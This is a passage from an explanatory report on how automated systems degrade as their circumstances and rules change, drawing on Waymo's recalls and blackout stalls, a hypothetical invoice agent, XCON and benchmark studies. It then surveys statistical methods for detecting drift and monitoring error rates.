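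Waymo (2026) reported to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The dark signals caused no notable trouble for the first few hours, but requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the confirmation checks.

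People had to retrieve the remaining cars, at least 63 times according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

The city's records show how other people were affected. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. Like the confirmation checks, the hotline depended on a limited number of people to answer requests that normally arrive one at a time. The agency warns that its records are incomplete because staff were busy with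 the emergency.

SFMTA also objects when companies treat such events as unforeseeable "edge cases" or "novel challenges", because a city knows that it will have power cuts and earthquakes. SFMTA is right that Waymo could have planned for a large blackout. But a test with one car at one dark junction would have gone well, even if repeated thousands of times. The Good-Turing estimate has the same limitation. It assumes that cases arrive independently, so an owner can't use it to anticipate a failure caused by hundreds of familiar cases at the same moment. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School notes that some robotaxis were blocking others during the blackout, a problem that is hard to solve if the company treats each car as independent.

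The growth of the automation helped create this case. A blackout was always possible in San Francisco, but a fleet of 20 cars probably could not have flooded Waymo's remote staff with requests. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there need to ask less often. The invoice company could have the same problem. Its agent might refer doubtful invoices to one clerk who can check 50 a day. If a large supplier then changed its invoice layout at the end of the year, the agent might correctly refer 400 invoices in one morning, leaving urgent payments waiting for more than a week.

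### The record since

Waymo filed at least four more recalls in the following year, the first of them over floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that detected water on a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road on April 20, slowed down and drove in. The recall covers systems dating back to March 2022, so unlike the school-bus recall, it isn't tied to one release. This looks more like a rare case from the tail, though the dates alone don't prove that every version since 2022 would have done the same. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive, which makes them less likely to meet a flood but doesn't correct how the software responds to one.

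Freeways were a larger problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo's taxi service began using California's freeways in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events from the following spring. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into planned construction zones. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software between June 16 and 29, and filed a recall for 3,871 vehicles.

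On November 5, three Waymo cars entered another freeway construction zone. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway driving in other states.

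Such incidents may recur partly because the term "construction zone" covers many different situations. The Phoenix cars failed to recognise closure signs. Near San Francisco, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. A fix can handle every known example and still not cover other combinations of signs, cones and traffic that nobody has recorded.

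Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo was still working to fix. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Engineers might well have tested hand signals and blocked views separately without testing this sequence. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the two recalls together cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

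### Failures in a fleet with few injuries

Waymo's published safety record is nevertheless good. In December 2025 the company said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That comparison depends on which human drivers and roads Waymo chose as a baseline. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) offers a partial outside check. The newspaper analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling.

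The recalls are compatible with a low injury rate, because most miles consist of ordinary driving and a crash rate mainly measures how well the cars handle it. The school-bus fault led to 12 citations and no collisions, so it added nothing to the injury figures, although a child could have stepped out in front of any of those cars. A low injury rate is good evidence that replacing human drivers with these cars has prevented injuries, but much weaker evidence that the cars can operate without engineers watching for new failures. Waymo had such engineers throughout, and they kept changing the software.

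The number of incidents can also rise while the rate falls. The Los Angeles Times analysis found fewer crashes per mile, yet accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road. The same can happen with new types of case. After 40,000 invoices, the chance that the next one is of a new type has fallen to 0.3%, half of what it was at 10,000. If the company responds by raising the agent's load from 1,000 invoices a week to 4,000, the agent will get 12 new types a week instead of three, twice as many as it was getting after its first ten weeks.

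## What happens as exceptions and fixes pile up?

When the invoice agent mishandles a new type of invoice, the quickest fix is usually to add a sentence to its prompt, which takes almost no work and can correct the error the same day. After a year or two, the prompt may contain dozens of these sentences, written by several people who were each thinking about one kind of invoice.

### The life of one assumption

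In a hypothetical example, every supplier sends one invoice per purchase order at launch. The builder tells the agent to find the order, check that its total equals the invoice total, and record the payment under the order's number. If an order already has a payment, the agent does not pay it again. These rules work for months.

Then a supplier starts sending one monthly invoice for all its orders. An invoice for $3,000 covers order 101, worth $1,000, and order 102, worth $2,000. It matches neither order, so the agent rejects it. Somebody adds a rule that when an invoice lists several orders, the agent compares the invoice total with the sum of the orders. The accounting program accepts only one order number per payment, so the rule also has the agent enter the first one.

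Two months later, the supplier has delivered all of order 103, a $1,000 order, and half of order 104, a $2,000 order. It correctly bills $2,000 for the two deliveries. The full orders add up to $3,000, so the agent follows the new rule and rejects the invoice. Somebody adds another rule that allows an invoice total below the sum of the orders.

Each rule fixed the invoice that led to it, but the assumption of one order per invoice is still present in at least four places:

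- **The prompt.** The check for double payments still looks up one order number. The company has paid for order 102, but the payment is under order 101. If the supplier bills order 102 again by mistake, the agent finds no payment and sends another $2,000.
- **The accounting program.** It shows $3,000 paid on a $1,000 order and nothing paid on order 102.
- **The monthly spending report.** It takes its figures from the accounting program, so the finance director sets aside $2,000 for a bill that the company has already paid.
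- **The tests.** The builder saved 200 invoices from launch with their right answers, and each answer has a single order number. The agent still passes all 200, because none of them is a combined invoice. If an engineer later solves the problem properly by recording a list of orders, the new version may fail all 200 tests even though it works.

Testing the rule for combined invoices would not have revealed the double payment, which happens only when a combined invoice is followed weeks later by a repeated bill.

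### Rules that apply to the same invoice

If the prompt contains 40 exception rules, the number of pairs that could conflict is

40 × 39 / 2 = 780.

The 40 rules also form 9,880 possible groups of three. Adding a 41st rule creates 40 new pairs. Two rules conflict only if some invoice triggers both and they require different actions, so most pairs are probably harmless, but the few harmful ones are difficult to find.

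Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices a week under 40 rules, and each rule applies to 1% of invoices, independently of the others. Any given pair of rules would apply to the same invoice only about once every ten weeks, but about 61 invoices a week would trigger at least two rules. A test set of 300 past invoices would contain, on average, only about 23 of the 780 possible pairs, so the agent would regularly encounter combinations that nobody had tested.

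The company could write a test for each pair, but at 15 minutes per test this would take 195 hours, or nearly five working weeks. A single made-up invoice that triggers ten rules would test 45 pairs at once. However, some rules can't apply to the same invoice, and if the agent gets a ten-rule invoice wrong, somebody still has to work out which rules caused the error.

### XCON and its 6,200 rules

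Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, had this problem on a much larger scale in the 1980s. It configured computer systems for customers' orders with XCON, an expert system, which is a program that applies if-then rules written by people. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year.

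This comes to about 60 changed rules a week. A set of 6,200 rules has more than 19 million pairs. If changes were spread evenly over the rules, about three quarters of these pairs would include at least one changed rule after a year, so a check of every pair would be mostly out of date by then.

XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987, but it was becoming harder to change. A company that only counts errors could miss this problem, because it first appears as extra work for the people who maintain the rules.

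DEC's products had become too complex for one person to keep track of, so staff divided the rules into modules and maintainers specialised in parts of the product range. DEC also developed a new rule language, RIME, and began to rewrite XCON in it. The 1987 paper assesses whether the new version could be easier to maintain, but DEC hadn't finished the rewrite, so the paper can't show how much work it eventually saved.

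### Corrections on top of corrections

An engineer can at least read an if-then rule and see when it applies. A model that has learned from data is harder to take apart. Sculley and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, describe this with the principle "changing anything changes everything". A learned model combines all its inputs, so a change to one input can alter how much weight the model gives to the others. (Technical debt is the later work that a quick solution creates.)

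The principle was about trained models and their inputs, but it plausibly extends to prompts, because a language model reads the whole prompt with every invoice. For example, the company might add the sentence "Freelancers often leave out their tax number, so check for it carefully." The agent then catches more incomplete invoices from freelancers, but it also starts referring invoices from foreign suppliers, who don't need a tax number, even though the new sentence doesn't mention them.

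In a correction cascade, a team corrects a model's output with a second model or step instead of changing the original, and may then correct the result again. Suppose the invoice agent's fraud model estimates a 1% risk for typical freelancer invoices when the real figure is 3%. The company adds a step that triples the estimate for freelancers. The agent refers any invoice rated above 5%, so these invoices still go through.

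Later the provider improves the model, but this makes the system as a whole worse. The model now correctly estimates 3%, which the extra step turns into 9%, so all 50 freelancer invoices a week go to a clerk.

Corrections can pile up until a team can't improve one part of a system without harming the whole, which Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock. One correction is easy to handle, as long as somebody remembers to remove it during an upgrade. If there are ten, each adjusted to the output of the one before, the company may have to adjust them all together.

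### How many instructions can a model follow?

A longer prompt could also make the agent worse at following each rule. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) tested this by asking 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of up to 500. When the list had 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them.

Newer models do better than that. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* describes a May 2026 rerun in which current models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. Arize sells tools for monitoring agents and hasn't yet written up the test as a formal paper, but its earlier runs on three of the old models roughly reproduced the original results.

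Even 99% of 5,000 words leaves out 50. The invoice agent can mishandle an invoice by breaking a single relevant rule, so the share of answers that obey every rule is the more useful measure. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that this share falls as instructions are added, even if each one is simple. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured it for essays with 10 to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid, an exact closing sentence and a number of paragraphs, using a program to check every rule. The table gives the percentage of essays that obeyed all of them.

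| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |

Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in a list of ten 93.8% of the time, but every rule in a list of 40 only 23.8% of the time. If it had followed each rule as reliably in the longer list, the second figure would have been about 77% (0.938^4), so the longer list probably made it less reliable on each rule. The task itself may explain part of the drop, because the essays had a fixed range of lengths and each required word left less room for the others. The paper has not been peer-reviewed.

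*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on harder rules, such as avoiding a certain letter or keeping every word within a certain length. GPT-5.5, the best of the models, satisfied all the rules less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half with three rules or fewer. On average, each added rule cut the pass rate for individual rules to about 92% of its previous value.

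This is compatible with GPT-5.5's result on 5,000 words, because a word stays in the report once the model has written it, whereas a limit on paragraphs applies until the end. Vasileva found that each added rule reduced compliance with rules about structure twice as much as compliance with rules about words. Failures on different rules were also nearly independent, so separating a few troublesome pairs of rules wouldn't have helped much. Asking the model to plan first made no difference, and letting it correct itself or try five times allowed it to handle only one or two more rules.

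These tests probably exaggerate the problem for the invoice agent, because every rule applied to every answer, whereas only a few of the agent's 40 exceptions apply to any one invoice. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) provides some evidence that this difference matters. In its experiment, GPT-4o mini replaced words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules. It could handle about 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text had to be replaced. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so these numbers are not a limit for current models.

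However, the model must detect that an exception applies before it can follow it. Kutomanov's review of earlier work includes AgentIF, a test with long instructions from real agent applications, some of them conditional. The best model tested followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely. Models have improved since, but AgentIF's instructions resemble the invoice agent's prompt much more closely than a list of keywords does.

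Old rules can cause mistakes even when the prompt also contains the new ones. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a series of updates to stored values and had to give the latest value of each. Accuracy fell as the number of earlier updates grew, even when the text stayed the same length. If the company adds "The limit is now $3,000" at the bottom of the prompt and leaves $5,000 at the top, the agent's job is harder than if the company had replaced the number.

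### Programs that agents extend again and again

Software benchmarks offer more direct evidence of what happens as fixes accumulate, because the same program has to keep working as its requirements grow. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent received new requirements and had to extend its earlier code. One problem begins with a search tool for Python files and later requires other programming languages and more complex searches. An agent that builds the tool around Python has to rewrite much of it later.

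None of the 15 models in the main comparison solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. It met the new requirements at 55 checkpoints (28.1%), but at 26 of those it failed at least one earlier requirement. The agents never saw the tests or their results.

The code also became more complicated. In 77% of the runs, a growing share of the program's complexity was in functions that were already complex. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints because the agent wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options instead of one piece of code that could handle them all. The same measure of complexity rose in 53% of the 473 human-maintained projects that Orlanski and colleagues examined. The comparison is inexact because those projects were already established, while the agents started from nothing.

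OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both and ten other models on FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks that begin with existing software. Each task has two to eight stages, and in the main test the agent receives up to two failure reports at each stage. GPT-6 Astra completed 72.1% of the tasks, one more task than GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models.

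The rise from 14.8% to 72.1% doesn't measure progress between models, because the tasks and scoring differ and FeatureLoop's agents get help. But FeatureLoop shows that newer models still have trouble with repairs:

- Only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first were fully correct after at most two corrections.
- When an agent did repair a particular requirement, another one was still unmet 20.9% of the time.
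- Of the requirements that had worked and came up for a later check, 11.4% failed it.

These figures pool all 12 models, some of which are much weaker than GPT-6 Astra. A model that is good at repairs can still break earlier work. Grok 4.6 recovered from the largest share of failures but was the worst at keeping working features intact.

Almost a third of the failures on tasks that no model completed happened because parts of the program held conflicting versions of the same information, compared with only 2.6% of the failures on tasks that at least one model completed. The invoice company has this kind of problem when its agent treats order 102 as paid on a combined invoice but its accounting program shows the order as unpaid, and changing the prompt again won't fix the accounting program.

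### Better rules and stronger models

A company could keep exceptions from piling up by merging them into a better general rule. This would work well for the combined invoices. The agent could match each line of an invoice to goods that the company has received but not yet paid for. That rule covers ordinary invoices, combined invoices, partial deliveries and repeated bills. Most of the work would be outside the prompt, since somebody would also have to change the accounting program, the spending report and the 200 tests.

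Other exceptions share no common principle. The American duties of July 2026 followed four different rules depending on the country of origin, and an importer could not reduce them to one. XCON's rules described particular products, and DEC handled the large number of rules mainly by organising them better.

Asking agents to write cleaner code has had mixed results. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. The code started out simpler, but in most cases it still got worse at about the same rate as without the prompt. GPT-5.5 also passed fewer checkpoints with the prompt (9.2%) than without it (14.8%). The problems had at most eight checkpoints, so the study could not detect a benefit that appears only after dozens of changes.

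Starting again from a complete list of requirements isn't obviously better either. In FeatureLoop, the models completed an average of 40.3% of tasks when given all the requirements at once and 51.6% when given them in stages, without any reports of failures. The staged runs gave the models more turns, which may explain much of the difference.

The other reply is that stronger models need fewer rules. A strong model may well recognise that a credit note means the supplier owes the company money, even without a rule saying so. FeatureLoop gives a rough idea of how far this can go. It examined 147 groups of requirements that came after the first stage, and only 16 were clear enough from the earlier requests for an agent to implement them in advance at little risk. Another 85 depended on information the agent didn't have yet, so even a perfect model could not have known what to build. The proportions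 could be quite different for invoices, but there too an agent can't know a new approval limit until somebody supplies it.

A company that upgrades its model could delete the rules that made up for the old model's weaknesses, but it must keep those that record facts about the business. The wording often doesn't show which kind a rule is. "Always refer invoices from this supplier" might be there because the old model misread the supplier's invoice layout, or because the supplier once overcharged the company by $40,000. If the person who added the rule has left and nobody wrote down the reason, keeping it is usually safest, so the prompt gets longer with every fix.

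## How can operators tell that an automation no longer fits its task?

A company can only write a new rule for an error that somebody has noticed, and many of the invoice agent's errors produce no warning. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists several ways this happens. An agent's output may break a business rule but be in the right format, so the next program accepts it. Or a company may send some of the work to a weaker model to save money, and accuracy then falls without triggering an alert. According to the paper, users typically notice such a decline long before the monitoring system detects it. The paper classifies failures but doesn't measure how common each one is.

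Operators can look for these failures in several ways, which differ mainly in how much information they need. The easiest information to get is the incoming invoices, because the company already has them, but one kind of change cannot be detected from the invoices alone.

### Two companies with identical invoices

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, receive invoices from the same distribution p(x) and use identical agents with the $5,000 approval limit. Company B has lowered its limit to $3,000 without updating its agent, as in the earlier example of concept shift. For invoices between the two amounts, the right outcome is "pay" at A and "refer" at B, so p(y|x) differs. A's agent makes 20 errors a week and B's makes 80.

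Now give both companies the same monitor, which sees only the invoices. Let T(x1, …, xn) be the probability that it raises an alarm after seeing the invoices x1 to xn. Its overall chance of raising an alarm is

P(alarm) = Σ T(x1, …, xn) p(x1) p(x2) … p(xn)

where the sum runs over every possible sequence of n invoices. The right answers, p(y|x), don't appear anywhere in this formula, so the result is the same for both companies. If the monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at A, it has a 5% chance of detecting the problem at B. A cleverer monitor or a larger n makes no difference.

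Watching the agent's output as well doesn't help, because its decisions, explanations and stated confidence depend on the invoice and the agent's instructions, which are the same at both companies. So a manager who tracks the share of invoices paid each week will see the same chart at A and B.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a similar result for models that rank shares. It shows that if only p(y|x) changes, no combination of error scores computed from the inputs detects the change better than chance. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) demonstrated the limit on 1.37 million loans. When he changed the outcomes but not the loan applications, the readings of all four of his monitors stayed the same in every period. This result was inevitable, so it confirms that his software works as intended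 but adds no evidence for the limit.

The proof applies only if the inputs stay the same. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that detectors without access to the right answers rely on the fact that inputs and right answers often change together. For example, some suppliers might respond to company B's new limit by splitting their bills into amounts just below $3,000, which a monitor could detect. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) points out that label shift also changes the distribution of inputs, p(x). In the earlier fraud example, if fraud rose from 1% to 3% of invoices, the number naming a new bank account would rise from about 15 to 25 a week.

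Monitoring inputs is therefore worthwhile, but a lack of alerts is not evidence that the rules are still the same. To find out whether the rules have changed, operators have to check them directly, as SkillGuard does for assumptions it can look up in public sources, or compare the agent's decisions with answers that are correct today.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test measures whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would explain. One of the simplest is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. To apply it to invoice amounts, the company works out, for every amount, what share of the launch invoices and what share of recent invoices fall below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. With n invoices in each sample, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds roughly

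1.36 × √(2/n).

Suppose that 60% of invoices were below $1,000 at launch and 50% are now, and that no other cutoff shows a larger gap. With 100 invoices in each sample, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects only gaps above 19 percentage points, so it misses this change. With 1,000, the threshold falls to 6 points and the test detects the change. With 10,000, the threshold is about 2 points, and the company will start to get alarms about changes too small to matter. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues in which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

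Testing many properties at once creates more false alarms. If the company tests 20 unrelated properties of its invoices every week at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a week when nothing has changed. It can avoid most of these false alarms by testing each property at the 0.25% level (5% divided by 20), but it will then need more data to detect a change of the same size.

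The best-known comparison of such tests is *Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018). They altered images from two standard collections in many ways, such as by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing most examples of one class. The method that worked best overall ran the images through a trained classifier and compared the classifier's outputs instead of the images themselves. The table gives the percentage of shifts this method detected.

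| Shifts tested | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Large changes | 82 | 96 | 100 |
| Small changes | 14 | 40 | 54 |
| Only 10% of images altered | 25 | 54 | 66 |

These results come from old image classifiers, so the percentages don't apply to invoices. The last row is still a useful warning, because many changes affect only a small part of an agent's work. When one supplier changes its billing, 95% of the invoices may look the same as before.

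A detected shift can also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly statistically significant difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had used for decades. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further right, but this did not noticeably harm the classifier.

The same shift can also have different causes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data. If the average invoice amount doubles, the company may have started buying larger machines, or the program that reads the PDFs may have started dropping decimal points. A manager who sees only the average can't tell whether to retest the agent or repair the PDF program. In experiments with simulated faults,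 separating the two causes generally gave better estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a low-effort way to find out whether a shift is harmful. Operators train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, then have a person check the model's answers on the inputs that look most distinctly new. The invoice company could give a clerk the 20 invoices from the week that least resemble earlier ones. If the agent has mishandled 10 of them, something is probably wrong, but this doesn't mean that it gets half of all invoices wrong, because the clerk has checked only unusual ones.

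### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Other methods try to estimate the error rate itself from unlabelled data, meaning cases for which nobody has supplied the right answer. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a method that uses the model's confidence. If the invoice agent got 980 of 1,000 launch invoices right, the company finds the threshold that the agent's confidence exceeded on exactly 980 of the 1,000. If its confidence exceeds that threshold on only 950 of 1,000 invoices in a later week, its estimated accuracy is 95%.

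In their experiments, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled data is as hard as finding the best possible model for that data, so any such method depends on assumptions about how the data have changed. At company B, the agent reports the same confidence about a $4,000 invoice as before, so the method still estimates the agent's accuracy at 98% when the true figure is 92%. A language model's confidence may be a poor guide even without a rule change because, as Vinay notes, these models rarely express uncertainty and often state wrong answers with authority.

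Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the model in use will make large errors, and raise an alarm if the share of cases it flags rises too far. The second model doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it mostly gives higher scores to cases with larger errors. The method detected 83% of the artificial shifts that increased errors, and about 11% of its alarms were false. On real differences between US states and years in census data, it detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. The census test counted any increase in error as harmful, however small, which partly explains the lower detection rate.

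Their control of false alarms depends on the assumption that harmless cases that look risky don't become more common. A company that starts buying from many reputable foreign suppliers could easily break this assumption. If the second model learned that foreign invoices are risky, it would raise an alarm even if the agent handled all the new ones correctly.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that generates many alternative sets of predictions that are plausible given the training data and finds the set that disagrees most with a deployed model's own. If the disagreement is much greater than it was on familiar data, D3M raises an alarm. With only 50 new cases, it detected 69% of harmful shifts in data on heart disease, 74% in photographs and 99% in images of tissue samples.

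The 69% is an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 33 points, so a hospital that set up D3M once could get a much better or much worse detector. An older method, Detectron, did better on the first two tasks (82% and 83%), but it needs the original training data and has to retrain models during monitoring. D3M also raised few false alarms on hospital records from after 2018, where the data had shifted but the model's accuracy had hardly fallen.

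The invoice company can't use D3M directly, because it would have to train part of a model that it only rents. It could run another company's model on the same invoices and count disagreements, which might show that one of them is misreading a new layout. But if both models have the $5,000 limit in their prompts, both will pay the $4,000 invoice. Solozobov lists this as the blind spot of comparing models, because all of them can get worse in the same way.

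### Rerunning cases with known answers

The company still has the 200 launch invoices that the agent's builder saved with their correct answers. It could run them through the agent every Monday, on a copy of the accounting program so that nobody gets paid twice. Because the invoices don't change, a new failure must come from the agent, its model or the software it uses. Scheduled tests are also well suited to catching unannounced model changes, since no one at the company would know to run a special test when one happened.

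If a change in the model affects 1% of invoices, the 200 cases have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If it affects one invoice in 1,000, the chance is 18%. Language models can also give different answers to the same input. If each case fails at random 2% of the time, about four will fail each Monday even when nothing has changed. The company can rerun each failed case three times. A case that normally passes will fail all three reruns about eight times in a million, so three more failures almost certainly reflect a real change.

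Saved cases are much less useful for detecting changes outside the agent. The agent can pass all 200 while mishandling a type of invoice that isn't among them, as the combined invoices showed. After the approval limit falls, some of the saved answers may also be wrong, so an agent that still uses the old $5,000 limit would score higher than one that uses the new limit. The company therefore has to keep adding recent invoices to the set and recheck the saved answers whenever a rule changes.

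### Using a second model as a grader

A company can also have another language model grade the agent's work. This costs far less than human checking, so the model can check every invoice. However, its grades can be wrong, and its mistakes may resemble the agent's.

Suppose the grader catches 15 of the agent's 20 weekly errors, misses 5 and wrongly marks 5 good decisions as errors. It reports 20 errors a week, which happens to be the right number. Then the approval limit falls, and nobody updates the instructions for the agent or the grader. The agent makes 60 more errors, the grader approves all of them, and its report still shows 20 errors.

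A small human audit can correct this. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two sources as follows:

estimated error rate = (share of unaudited cases that the grader marks wrong) + (share of audited cases that people mark wrong − share of the same cases that the grader marks wrong)

If people audit 100 random invoices after the limit falls, they should find about 8 errors, while the grader finds about 2. The estimate is then 2% + (8% − 2%) = 8%, which is correct. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however bad the grader is.

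The grader's quality determines how much it adds to the audit. In this example, 100 audits combined with the grader are at first as precise as about 160 audits without it. After the limit falls, they are only as precise as about 107, because the grader contributes nothing on the errors it can't detect. A grader is therefore least useful when a rule has changed and the grader hasn't been given the new one.

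Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a small language model that answered questions. At each step, the monitor received one human-checked answer and 15 that only a grader had checked. Harder questions began at step 200, and the model's average error passed the permitted level at step 280. Using both kinds of answers, the monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 using the human-checked answers alone. With a stronger grader, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at step 450. These improvements are useful, but even with GPT-4.1, people had to check about 170 answers between the error passing the limit and the alarm.

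Part of this delay arises because the monitor tracks the average error rate since launch. If the invoice agent has run for 50 weeks at 2% errors and then jumps to 8%, the average takes another ten weeks to reach 3%, even if the company knows about every error. This kind of monitor is better suited to slow, lasting decline than to the sudden jumps that are likely with agents.

Graders also go out of date, because the rules in their prompts can become obsolete and providers change and retire the models they run on. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* studied graders and found regressions when new models replaced old ones. If the agent's reported error rate jumps on the day the company upgrades its grader, the agent itself may not have changed. To find out, the company can run the old and new graders on the same invoices and compare both with human answers.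 Those answers have to be recent, because a grader that agrees perfectly with last year's auditors will approve a $4,000 payment that this year's auditors would reject.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct method is to have people check a random sample of the agent's decisions. The sample must come from all invoices, including those the agent rejected. If staff check only the cases the agent refers to them, they will never see the payments it was confident about but got wrong.

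Suppose the company audits 100 invoices a week. At the normal 2% error rate, it finds two errors a week on average, but by chance it will find five or more about once in 20 weeks. If the true rate rises to 5%, it will find five or more in only about 56% of weeks. An alarm that goes off at five errors and judges each week separately wastes information, because three weeks in a row with four errors each would never trigger it.

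The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up evidence across weeks. E. S. Page introduced it in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) for checking goods in factories. To detect a rise from 2% to 5%, the company keeps a running score S that starts at zero. After each audited invoice it calculates

S_new = max(0, S_old + w)

where w depends on what the auditor found:

- for an error, w = ln(0.05/0.02) = 0.916;
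- for a correct decision, w = ln(0.95/0.98) = −0.031.

An error is 2.5 times as likely at the 5% rate as at the 2% rate, so it raises the score. A correct decision is slightly more likely at the 2% rate, so it lowers the score a little, and about 30 correct decisions cancel one error. The score never falls below zero, so a long good period can't offset later errors. The company raises an alarm when the score reaches 4. Five errors in 23 consecutive audits are enough, even if the score starts at zero.

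When the error rate is 2%, the score tends to fall. At 5% it rises by an average of

0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.031 ≈ 0.0163

per audit. Dividing 4 by 0.0163 gives roughly 250 audits before the alarm, or two and a half weeks. The agent makes 30 more errors a week than before, so about 75 extra errors pass in that time.

A lower alarm level would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. The table gives approximate averages for 100 audits a week.

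| Alarm level | Audits before the alarm, after a rise to 5% | Extra errors in that time | Time between false alarms at 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 185 | 55 | 4 months |
| 4 | 245 | 75 | 13 months |
| 5 | 305 | 90 | 3 years |
| 6 | 370 | 110 | 8½ years |

(The simple division slightly overstates the delay. Allowing for the floor at zero and the size of each jump makes it about 40 audits shorter at every level.)

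Raising the level by one point adds about 60 audits to the delay and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. The best level depends on how much disruption a false alarm causes. One every four months is easy to accept if a clerk loses an afternoon to it, but a higher level may be better if the company stops all payments at every alarm.

The test reacts faster to a larger change. When the lower approval limit raises the error rate to 8%, the alarm comes after about 90 audits, or less than a week. But a rise to 3% could go unnoticed for a long time, because the score still tends to fall at any error rate below about 3.3%. A company that wants to catch such small rises has to design the test for them and will need many more audits.

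This works only if the auditors know the current rules. If they also believe that the limit is $5,000, they will mark 60 wrong payments a week as correct, so they should not rely on the same document as the agent's builder. It also helps if auditors decide on each invoice before they see what the agent did, since people who see a plausible answer first may simply accept it.

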